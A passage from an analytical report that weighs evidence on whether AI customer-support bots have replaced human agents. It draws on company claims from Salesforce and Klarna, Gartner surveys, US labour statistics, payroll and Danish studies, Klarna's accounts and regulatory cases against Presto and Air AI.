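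The company then described the change more gently. A spokesperson told KTVU that support cases had declined, that Salesforce no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers and that it had moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. Earlier, when Agentforce had handled only half a million conversations, Benioff had said that about half of the 9,000 support agents could switch to other roles, according to Martin in *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"*.

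If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, at least 3,000 of the 4,000 left the support headcount some other way. At an annual turnover of 20%, the rate Klarna reports for its own staff, about 1,800 of the 9,000 people would leave in a year. If none were replaced, that would still leave at least 1,200 of the reduction unexplained. Turnover may have been higher, some of the 9,000 may have been contractors, or Salesforce may have laid people off. It had already planned 1,000 job cuts across the company in February 2025, but KTVU doesn't report how many were in support.

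The volume of conversations also looks too small to explain a cut of this size. Salesforce introduced Agentforce in support at the start of 2025, so 1.5 million conversations by late August is roughly 190,000 a month. The 4,000 agents no longer in support would have worked about 640,000 hours a month. To replace them all, the bot would have had to save about 3.4 hours of labour per conversation, or 1.7 hours if monthly volume had reached twice that average by late August. Klarna's figures imply a saving of three to six minutes per conversation.

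Salesforce's support engineers deal with long technical problems, so some of the bot's conversations probably saved an hour or more, but the average conversation is unlikely to have done so. More likely, AI was one of several reasons for the reduction, or the figure of 9,000 included people who did much more than answer customers. A former employee called Benioff's account an outright lie in a widely shared LinkedIn post, but Mitchell reported no better count from that person.

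Benioff was also selling Agentforce, and Salesforce's own support operation is the product's most visible demonstration. Mitchell reports that the number of companies building on Agentforce had risen from 8,000 to 12,500 in three months. ServiceNow, a competitor, reportedly kept its headcount steady although its AI agents deflected 75% of queries. If both accounts are accurate, the company that deflected more contacts cut fewer people, so headcount depends on how managers use the time saved as well as on how many contacts the bot deflects.

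Nothing published since suggests that Salesforce has reversed the cut. In an account written about a year after the launch, Salesforce again reported moving hundreds of support engineers to other jobs and leaving vacancies unfilled. It also reported that the bot had a resolution rate of 63% over 2.6 million conversations, compared with the 85% reported earlier in 2025. The questions may have become harder as the bot took on more of them, or Salesforce may have changed how it counts resolutions. Another Salesforce article describes the process under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing", although by Benioff's count the support team shrank by 44%.

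### Cuts announced in 2026

Large employers have continued to cut call centre work. In July 2026 Centrica, which owns the energy supplier British Gas, announced that it would cut 1,300 call centre jobs because customers were moving to digital channels and preferred AI, according to Al-Ittihad's *شركة تُلغي مئات الوظائف.. وتبرر* (2026), an Arabic news report. Customers may also switch to chat because the phone queue is long, so a fall in calls is weak evidence of what they prefer.

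Barclays announced in October that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, during 2026. Its finance director, Anna Cross, said that better customer-facing technology had reduced call centre volumes by 10% in a year (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs*). About 60% of the restructuring concerns "support functions", meaning internal departments, including software developers, rather than customer support. Barclays did not say how many of the 5,000 jobs are in call centres.

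It is too early to call either of these cuts lasting. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within about four weeks, but Klarna's chief executive took 15 months to express regret. Salesforce's reduction has lasted more than a year since Benioff announced it, making it the best-documented lasting cut, though AI's role in it is uncertain.

### What a reversal can show

A company's decision to reverse support staff cuts is useful evidence when it shows what the company failed to measure. Commonwealth Bank counted the calls its bot removed but overlooked how many were still arriving. Klarna's chief executive blamed too much focus on cost, and the company's average satisfaction score could have hidden poor service on complex problems. Both bots might still have performed as the companies claimed.

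Reversing a cut is weak evidence of what AI can do. Even with a bot that worked perfectly, Commonwealth Bank would have needed its 45 workers if calls had risen quickly enough. A lasting cut doesn't prove that a bot replaced the workers either, because the company may have accepted longer queues, lost customers or moved the work to a supplier. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need total contacts, repeat contacts and waiting times from before and after the cut, and the hours that suppliers billed. None of the three companies has published all of these.

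### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Reversals are more newsworthy than lasting cuts, so the press will report a larger share of them. Suppose 200 companies cut support staff after introducing a bot, and 20 later reverse the cut. If journalists cover half of the reversals but only one in 20 of the lasting cuts, readers will see ten reversals and nine lasting cuts. Reversals will make up more than half of the cases they know about, although the true rate is 10%.

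However, some reversals go unreported, which makes them look less common than they are. An October 2026 Associated Press article carried by KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that it was unclear how common reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that sells employment tests, told the AP that companies don't always announce them, partly because shareholders may have liked the original cut. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower pay. A company that rehires through a supplier in another country would probably not appear in a list of reversals.

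The three well-known cases became public for different reasons. Klarna's hiring of two people was news only because the company had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. Commonwealth Bank's mistake came out because its agents were employees whose union could take the bank to a tribunal. Agents at an outsourcing firm in another country would have had much more trouble disputing a client's call figures, and the client would have had no job cut to announce. Salesforce's cut became known because its chief executive mentioned it on a podcast.

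Much of the effect on jobs may fall in places where companies do not reverse their cuts. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Microsoft, Uber and other large companies were expanding their use of AI in support, with the largest effects on jobs likely in countries such as India and the Philippines, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026). Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, and few of those losses are documented in case reports.

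Companies also have reasons to credit or blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Salesforce sells AI, so it benefits when a cut seems to show that its product works. Other companies might rather tell investors about AI than about weak sales. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI "as a cover" for cutting costs. Information Age reported that the bank had also hired more than 100 software engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia. If a company introduces a bot and moves jobs abroad in the same year, the bot can seem to have caused the job losses at home.

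Companies can also have reason to deny that AI caused job cuts, especially when politicians are watching. The Australian phone company Telstra announced more than 500 job cuts in 2025 and said that they did not result from its use of AI. *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (The Queenslander, 2026) describes a two-day parliamentary grilling of the heads of Australia's four largest banks in November 2026.

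An honest company may call a job cut "AI-related" because AI has taken over the work or because the company wants to free money to invest in AI, a reason the Associated Press found among recent announcements. In the second case, the workers' tasks may go undone or fall to their colleagues. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that by September 2026 employers had cited AI in 21% of announced job cuts in the United States, more often than any other reason. That share depends on the reasons employers give, so it can rise when AI becomes a more acceptable explanation, even if AI takes over no more work.

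## Manager surveys and employment records

Klarna and Salesforce can describe what happened in their own support teams, but manager surveys and employment records cover many companies, so they give a better idea of how common it is. One in five customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in late 2025 said they had cut agents because of AI. The number of customer service representatives in the US fell by almost 10% between May 2023 and May 2025, according to official figures. AI probably caused some of that fall, but nobody has yet measured how much.

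### What managers told Gartner

Gartner surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders worldwide in September and October 2025 and published the results in stages. Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), released in December, also reported that 55% of leaders had stable staffing while serving more customers, and that 42% of organisations were hiring for specialised roles such as conversational AI designer.

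In April 2026, Gartner (2026) published more results from the same survey. This time it led with the finding that 31% of leaders had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned to make them by the end of March 2027. Another result was that 63% were shrinking frontline staff gradually by not replacing people who left, and 80% felt pressure to change their workforce.

The 20% and 31% figures come from the same 321 leaders, so the difference between them does not show that AI-driven cuts rose by half in five months. The 20% had already reduced staff by some method, while the 31% includes leaders who were only planning layoffs. Anyone who had already laid off agents because of AI should appear in both groups, so at most 20% of leaders can have made such layoffs, and at least 11 of the 31 percentage points are plans.

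Gartner does not explain why two other results overlap. The 55% of leaders with stable staffing and the 63% with shrinking staff add up to 118%, so if Gartner asked everyone both questions, at least 18% must have given both answers. Perhaps they were describing this year's staffing and next year's plans. Either way, the 63% is poor evidence of how many jobs had been lost by October 2025.

The survey also gives a leader who cut three agents the same weight as one who cut 4,000. If all the companies were the same size and the 20% had each cut a tenth of their agents, total staffing would have fallen by 2%. If they had each cut 44%, as Salesforce did, it would have fallen by 9%. Gartner's releases omit the size of the cuts, the number of agents the companies employ and how Gartner chose the 321 leaders. Even if the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 24%. If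 it was made up mostly of Gartner's own contacts, the estimate could be further off.

It is also unclear whether leaders counted agents who, like Klarna's, work for outsourcing firms. A leader whose supplier now provides 200 fewer agents could truthfully report that staffing was stable. Leaders who attributed staffing changes to AI were also relying on their own judgement, without a comparison group.

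Gartner sells research and advice to the kind of people it surveys. In each of these releases it points clients to a longer report, and in April an analyst warned that leaders without a workforce plan would have one "handed to them". This gives Gartner a reason to publish results that make managers feel they need guidance, as both "only 20%" and "31%" can, though it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

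### The rehiring forecast

Gartner's *50% of Organizations Will Abandon Plans to Reduce Customer Service Workforce* (2025) predicts that half of the companies that expected large cuts will drop those plans by 2027. The 50% figure is a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for a survey result. The release also cites a poll of 163 leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep human agents. The poll gives the forecast little support, because a company can keep some human agents and still dismiss most of them.

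In the second forecast, made in February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. Gartner reasoned that AI was not mature enough to replace human agents and that the wider economy had influenced most recent cuts. The second reason weakens the forecast as evidence about AI, because a company that cut staff in a weak economy may rehire when business improves, however well its AI works.

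Gartner does not explain in either release how it arrived at 50%. It could test the rehiring forecast by counting how many of the roughly 64 surveyed leaders who had cut agents have since rehired. None of these releases includes such a count. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

Even a reliable count might not be very informative, because the forecast is easy to fulfil. Support jobs have high turnover, so a company that cuts 100 agents and later replaces five who resign would count as having hired people for similar work. Klarna's pilot would probably count too, although it began with two agents. A better measure would be the share of lost jobs that came back.

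### The official US count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment in each occupation from a large survey of employers. In the year to May 2025, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. These figures imply that about 2.58 million remained, compared with the Bureau's estimate of 2,858,710 in May 2023.

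| Date | Customer service representatives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2,858,710 | Employer survey |
| May 2024 | About 2.71 million | Calculated from the reported fall |
| May 2025 | About 2.58 million | Calculated from the reported fall |
| 2025 | 2,666,000 | Starting point of the official projection |
| 2035 | 2,524,100 | Official projection |

The projection starts from a higher number than the survey's for the same year, probably because the projection includes workers the survey leaves out, such as the self-employed.

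The survey is large but slow to register change. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that each estimate combines six rounds of answers collected over three years. The rounds behind the May 2025 estimate run from November 2022 to May 2025. If the Bureau built the previous year's estimate the same way, the two share four rounds, and the 4.8% fall depends largely on replacing answers from late 2021 and early 2022 with answers from late 2024 and early 2025. Some of the fall may therefore have happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a sharp drop in 2025 would show up only in part. Although the figures are good evidence that the occupation is shrinking, they are a poor guide to when the decline began.

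The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a much slower decline than its recent counts show. In August 2026 it projected that the occupation would lose 141,800 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 5%, while total employment grows by 3%. It expects self-service systems, social media and mobile apps to take over simple tasks, especially in retail, and their capabilities to grow only gradually. But the employer survey recorded a fall of 4.8% in a single year. At that rate, the occupation would lose 39% of its jobs in a decade.

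The Bureau's previous projection was for employment to fall from about 2.8 million in 2024 to 2.7 million in 2034, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Employment was already at about that level in 2025, nine years early, at 2,666,000. The new projection starts from this lower number and is again for a 5% decline over ten years.

None of these figures establishes a cause. The Bureau has begun to classify occupations by their exposure to AI, and TechInformed reports that customer service representatives are among the 206 occupations in the highest group. The classification shows where AI could help with or do more of the work. It does not predict that the jobs will disappear. Employment has fallen faster in some other exposed occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2025, it fell by 26.2% among credit authorisers and related clerks and by 20.8% among radio and television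 announcers. Generative AI is unlikely to explain most of the decline in broadcasting jobs, and support work had also been moving to self-service systems for decades.

An occupation can shrink this quickly without mass layoffs. The Bureau expects about 289,500 openings for customer service representatives each year, equal to 11% of the jobs, all to replace people who retire or move to another kind of work. If employers had filled a little over half of those openings, employment would have fallen by about 130,000 with nobody dismissed.

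### Young workers in US payroll records

Payroll records show more directly that employers have been hiring less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the software company's assist tool.

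The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do or speed up, then followed employment in each group by age, starting in November 2022. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

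The 19% shortfall covers software developers, accountants and many others as well as support workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young customer support workers has fallen substantially, and they chart the occupation separately, but they give no figure for its shortfall.

The figure has also changed between versions of the paper, partly because the method changed. The main figure was a 13% relative decline in the first version, in August 2025, and 16% in a later one. Both came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The latest version uses the simpler comparison above, by which the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

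Employers have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, and young workers have been leaving those jobs at a lower rate. This fits Gartner's finding that companies shrink more often through attrition than through layoffs. Counts of announced job cuts therefore miss most of the change, because a company that stops recruiting has no cuts to announce.

Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to complete tasks for them or to work on tasks with them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have Claude complete tasks for them. In the more recent data, customer service is among the occupations with the most use of this kind.

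### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and other economists have proposed several alternative explanations. The researchers tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed groups again after adjusting for other occupational features. The table shows the gap in employment growth between those two groups for workers aged 22 to 25.

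| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1† |
| All three | −8.0* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. †Marginally significant.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. But the sensitivities come from data before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

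Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well during the pandemic in 2020, so some decline was likely anyway. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed group, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap. Something else, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt young graduates. AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. This uncertainty matters less for customer support, because the job typically requires only a high school diploma. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment still fell in the group most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

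Offshoring is the most serious alternative explanation for customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations exposed to AI also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. These jobs are hard to move abroad, so offshoring can't explain the whole pattern. But the test shows little about phone and chat support, which companies have been sending abroad for decades. The study's main results would look much the same if AI had reduced hiring of receptionists and software developers while cheaper agents abroad had replaced American support agents.

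Employment in the countries that receive the work would help to separate the effects of offshoring and automation. If American companies were only moving support jobs abroad, the number of agents in the Philippines and India should rise as the American number falls, whereas both should fall if bots were doing the work. The closest evidence is Revelio Labs' estimate of worldwide call centre employment, which has fallen since the end of 2023. Offshoring alone would leave the world total roughly unchanged, so the fall suggests that something besides offshoring is reducing employment. However, the estimate is weaker evidence than payroll records because Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which many call centre agents may not have.

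The payroll sample may also not represent the country well. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and could be zero. The payroll gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21.3 and 23.1 points. Retail employs 15% of customer service representatives, more than any other industry, but is underrepresented in the payroll sample.

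Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Their main conclusion, that young people are getting fewer jobs in exposed occupations at these firms, still holds despite these doubts. The size of the national effect, and AI's share of it, are much less certain.

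The records are also weak evidence against Gartner's rehiring forecast. The gap was still widening in June 2026, and it might have begun to narrow if companies had been rehiring large numbers of young agents by then. The evidence is weak because customer support is only one of many exposed occupations, and companies might have rehired older workers or agents abroad.

### Denmark

The American payroll data show which occupations could use AI but not which employers do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected data on actual use by surveying about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including customer support. Statistics Denmark linked the workers' answers to official records of monthly pay and hours up to December 2024. Earlier versions of the paper were titled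 *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after November 2022. Users earned 4% to 9% more than non-users, depending on whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, but they had already earned more before November 2022. Afterwards, their pay and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day.

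The researchers also compared the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with the rest. Total hours changed by the same amount in both groups, again to within 2%. As in the United States, young people's employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, including customer support, but their share of jobs fell no faster at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

Even allowing for statistical error, chatbots could have reduced the young workers' share by at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Since these were 43% of the total, that is at most 0.14 points across all workplaces. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8%, so chatbot adoption could explain no more than a quarter of the fall.

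Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay or employment in their first two years when workers used them as tools. It is much weaker evidence about support bots, because Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about chatbots that they and their colleagues use. A company that has a bot answering its customers but doesn't encourage its agents to use ChatGPT would be in the comparison group. If its bot reduced hiring, the resulting fall in young people's jobs would appear in the data as unrelated to AI adoption.

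Estimates for single occupations are also imprecise, so an effect in customer support alone could be larger than 2%. If every employer had hired less because it expected AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the drop in hiring. The data end in December 2024, before the American gap grew between July 2025 and June 2026.

Evidence on pay is similarly mixed. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared US occupations with more and less exposure and found that earnings rose in the highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. Average earnings can rise without anyone getting a raise if employers hire fewer beginners, who are usually paid less.

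### Why jobs can hold steady while productivity rises

As at Commonwealth Bank, rising demand can use up the time AI saves. If AI shortens the average contact by 10% and 11% more contacts reach agents, the company needs about as many agents as before. Some of the 55% of leaders who told Gartner they had stable staffing and more customers may be in this position. Others may have let queues grow or used a bot to handle the extra contacts.

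The time saved can also go into other work. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. In Gartner's survey, 85% of leaders were adding tasks to agents' jobs, and 75% were moving agents into new roles. An agent is more useful to the company if they solve problems faster and spend the spare hour calling customers who might cancel, but a count of support contacts won't include those calls.

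Employment also falls slowly when companies reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. If agents become 5% more productive and 11% leave each year, a company can turn the whole gain into a smaller workforce by leaving a little under half of the vacancies unfilled for a year. Until then it has more agents than it needs. Companies with lower turnover will take longer, and some may use the gain to answer customers faster instead of cutting jobs.

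### Why jobs can fall without a measured productivity gain

A support bot can reduce the number of agents a company needs and still make the remaining agents look less productive. Suppose a company receives 1,000 contacts a day, of which 600 are easy and take an agent four minutes each, and 400 are hard and take 15 minutes each. Agents work seven hours a day. If a bot solves 400 of the easy contacts for good, the company needs about 16 agents instead of 20, but each agent handles about 37 contacts a day instead of 50.

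| | Before the bot | After the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts handled by agents | 1,000 | 600 |
| Agents' average time per contact | 8.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| Agents needed | 20 | 16 |
| Contacts handled by agents, per hour of their work | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| All contacts, per hour of agents' work | 7.1 | 8.8 |

The company needs about a fifth fewer agents, and each works exactly as fast as before on any given type of contact. But contacts per agent hour fall by 26%, because the contacts left for agents are harder. If the company also counts the contacts the bot solved, contacts per agent hour rise by 24%. A manager who looks only at the agents' own numbers would see fewer jobs and lower productivity.

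If a company replaces 100 American agents with 100 agents in Manila, the official US count of agents falls by 100, even though the same number of people are doing the same work. If the new agents work for a supplier, the company's revenue per employee also rises, so it looks more productive although nobody is handling contacts any faster.

Companies can also cut jobs by giving worse service. If a company hides its phone number and some customers give up, it needs fewer agents even though its bot and staff aren't solving more problems. Employment records would show the job losses but not the decline in service.

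A company can stop hiring because it expects AI to take over work that AI cannot yet do. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest such hiring freezes as one possible reason young people's employment fell at workplaces that had not adopted chatbots. The remaining agents then handle more contacts each, and customers wait longer, until the AI improves or the company starts hiring again.

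## Checking company figures against accounts, filings and enforcement cases

Employment records cover too many companies to test any one company's claims about its AI. A company's own accounts can sometimes do so, because a bot that does the work of hundreds of agents should reduce support spending. Klarna's accounts have a separate line for "customer service and operations", which outsiders can compare with the $39 million the company credited to its bot in its prospectus.

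### Klarna's support costs

Fintech Takes quoted the annual costs from the prospectus. The later figures come from Klarna's interim accounts for the first nine months of 2025 and from Klarna (2026) for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Cost ($ million) | Average per quarter ($ million) | Change on a year earlier | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 287 | 72 | – | Yes |
| 2023 | 240 | 60 | −16% | Yes |
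| 2024 | 203 | 51 | −15% | Yes |
| January to September 2025 | 155 | 52 | +5% | No |
| January to June 2026 | 112 | 56 | +10% | No |

Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before Klarna launched the bot, and by $37 million in 2024, the launch year.

The accounts do not confirm the claimed $39 million saving, even though it is close to the $37 million fall in spending, because they contain no figure for what Klarna would have spent without the bot. If the bot saved $39 million in 2024, Klarna would have spent about $242 million without it, slightly more than in 2023. Other assumptions about spending without the bot give very different savings.

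| Assumption about 2024 without the bot | Cost without the bot ($ million) | Implied saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall by another 16% | 201 | None |
| Costs stay at the 2023 level | 240 | 37 |
| Costs grow by 14%, in line with the value of purchases made through Klarna | 274 | 71 |

The first assumption is harsh, because a growing company can't cut its support costs by a sixth every year. The last is generous, because support costs fell in 2023 even though purchases also grew that year. Klarna's own figure is close to the middle row. The accounts are compatible with savings anywhere from zero to nearly twice what Klarna claimed.

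Klarna spent $148 million in the first nine months of 2024, including $44 million in the third quarter, so it spent an average of $52 million a quarter in the first half. If costs had kept falling at the 2023 pace, they would have averaged about $51 million a quarter in that half. Costs in the bot's first months therefore don't stand out from the earlier trend, although Klarna said the bot was handling two-thirds of chats within a month of launch. Supplier contracts may have delayed the savings, and costs might have stopped falling in 2024 without the bot.

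### What else could have lowered the costs

Klarna's total full-time workforce fell by 21% in each of 2023 and 2024, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. In the filing, Klarna attributed this to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" as well as to AI. Its support agents mostly work for suppliers, but the cost line also covers "operations", and some of those staff are probably Klarna's own. Cutting their jobs would have reduced the reported cost in both years.

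Klarna also sold Klarna Checkout, which ran payment pages for online shops, in 2024. Any support questions from its users would have gone with it. AI may even have contributed to the 2023 fall, since Klarna gave its human agents an assist tool before it launched the bot.

Some of the bot's cost may also appear elsewhere in the accounts. If Klarna records what it pays OpenAI under "technology and product development", its reported support costs would fall by more than the company saved. Technology and product development costs rose from $309 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $358 million in the same months of 2025. Klarna hasn't published how much of the rise, if any, came from the bot.

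### Costs since the bot's first year

Siemiatkowski announced the later figures, the work of 853 agents and $60 million in savings, with Klarna's results for the third quarter of 2025. The accounts for that quarter show customer service and operations costs of $53 million, 20% more than a year earlier.

These numbers can both be right. Klarna spent about $210 million on this line in the 12 months to September 2025. If the $60 million is an annual saving, it would have spent $270 million without the bot, 12% more than in 2023. That is plausible, because its active users grew by 32% in those 12 months alone.

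Spending per user is therefore a fairer measure for Klarna than total spending. The company spent about $2.18 per active user in 2024 and about $1.84 in the 12 months to September 2025, a fall of 16%. Some of that fall may reflect new users who had not yet bought much and so had few questions.

The decline then stopped. Klarna spent 93 cents per active user in the first half of 2026, compared with 92 cents in the first half of 2025. One possible reason is that the company was paying for better human support, having recruited its own agents and moved employees into customer service. Exchange rates may also have contributed. At least 62% of Klarna's employees worked in Sweden and Germany at the end of 2024, and the dollar weakened in the first half of 2025, so the same European wages would cost more in dollars a year later. The accounts don't show that the bot was still reducing support costs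 two years after its launch, though costs might have risen faster without it.

### Three levels of checking

Klarna's prospectus contains both the $203 million and the $39 million, but they went through different checks. The $203 million comes from annual accounts, which an outside auditor has to examine. An auditor tests samples of invoices and payroll records and checks that the company has recorded its costs in the right line and year. If Klarna had left out a large supplier's bill, the auditor would have had a good chance of noticing, but auditing a cost line does not involve finding out why it fell.

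The $39 million is an estimate by Klarna's managers, but the law on selling shares makes it more reliable than an advertisement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act against a company that raises money using an untrue or misleading statement about something important to investors. Under one of the main provisions, the SEC has to prove only negligence, not an intent to deceive, according to its *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

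Investors can also sue. One Klarna investor, Dilip Nayak, alleged in December 2025 that the company and 15 banks that sold its shares had understated the risk of lending to people for small purchases such as fast food, according to Bloomberg Government's *Klarna IPO Lowballed Burrito Loan Model's Risk, Suit Says* (2025). The suit is about credit losses, not AI, but the threat of such suits gives a company and its banks a reason to check every number in a prospectus.

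Press releases usually get the least checking, although a listed company can still be liable for misleading investors in one. Klarna wasn't listed in February 2024, when it first claimed that its bot did the work of 700 agents.

For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026), a listed company, reported an "adjusted" operating profit of $91 million, compared with an operating profit of $27 million in its accounts. It listed the costs it had left out, including $38 million of pay in shares, so readers can reconcile the two figures. Klarna has published no similar reconciliation between the work of 853 agents and its support costs.

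Companies can also choose a measure that excludes support costs. Siemiatkowski said in the same release, "We measure our progress in transaction margin dollars." This is revenue minus the costs of processing payments, funding loans and covering credit losses. Customer service costs are subtracted later, so the measure would be the same whether the bot saved $60 million or nothing. None of the nine highlights Klarna (2026) listed for the third quarter of 2026 included a figure about customer support.

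In Klarna's *2024 KBAB Annual Report*, which covers the group's bank, managers said that generative AI had helped keep operating expenses before credit losses flat at 19.7 billion kronor. That total includes interest, which rose from 3.1 billion to 4.6 billion kronor. Without interest, expenses fell by about 9%, a better result than the one the managers described. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from that of other changes at the bank that year.

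The starting date of a comparison also matters. In its release for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna said that revenue had grown by 104% since the end of 2022 while operating expenses had fallen by 8%, and it credited "AI-enabled productivity". That period starts more than a year before Klarna launched the bot, so it includes a year in which support costs fell by $47 million without it.

### Presto's automated orders

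Legal liability makes a company's figures more reliable only if someone inside the company checks them. Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. Between November 2021 and January 2023, it told investors that the system completed 95% or more of orders automatically, a rate it called both "automated order completion" and "non-intervention".

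The SEC found that the rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Presto began installing the first version of its own system in September 2022. The software turned the customer's speech into text but could not process an order alone, so workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and typed in every order. These workers still entered about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

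With the first version, restaurant staff might have stepped in for five out of 100 orders, while remote workers entered all 100. The restaurant saved labour, but the automation rate was zero. A support bot could produce the same result if its vendor had people abroad writing or approving the answers. The client would see 100% deflection and its own agents would have less to do, but an economist would be wrong to count any of those contacts as automated.

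Presto's figure was also too high by its own definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed that, at restaurants using its own technology, an average of 85% of orders went through without help from restaurant staff, and that only some locations had reached 95%.

Before September 2022, all the units Presto had installed ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto described to investors as "our technology". The 95% to 99% rates Presto reported in that period came from this supplier, and Presto had not verified them.

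A Presto executive objected in January 2023 that the company was giving investors its 95% figure without telling them that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The claim that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking appeared in five registration statements, which companies file before selling shares, between October 2022 and May 2023. The SEC found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate.

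Presto corrected the record in filings between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. An analyst who followed the company's shares had taken "non-intervention" to mean no human intervention until reading the new disclosures. By then Presto had raised about $65 million in two share offerings during the period covered by the order.

The SEC ended the case in January 2025 by ordering Presto to stop breaking the law, and Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The agency imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and its steps to correct its disclosures, and it also considered Presto's financial condition (SEC, 2025). Nasdaq had already suspended trading in the shares in August 2024. A listed company reported a misleading automation rate for more than a year and corrected it publicly only after a regulator began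 inquiring. This is a reason to give a figure in a filing more weight than one in an advertisement, but not much more if the filing doesn't define it.

### Air AI and DoNotPay

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with false claims to buyers, sued Air AI in August 2025. The company sold small businesses a phone system that it advertised as able to replace human customer service representatives. The software could supposedly hold long phone conversations with "infinite memory" and "perfect recall", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

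According to the FTC's complaint (2025), Air AI sold coaching, a package of business services and licences to resell those services. It told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and promised refunds to those who didn't earn a set amount, typically two or three times their investment. The FTC alleged that buyers lost as much as $250,000 each and that most who asked for refunds did not get them.

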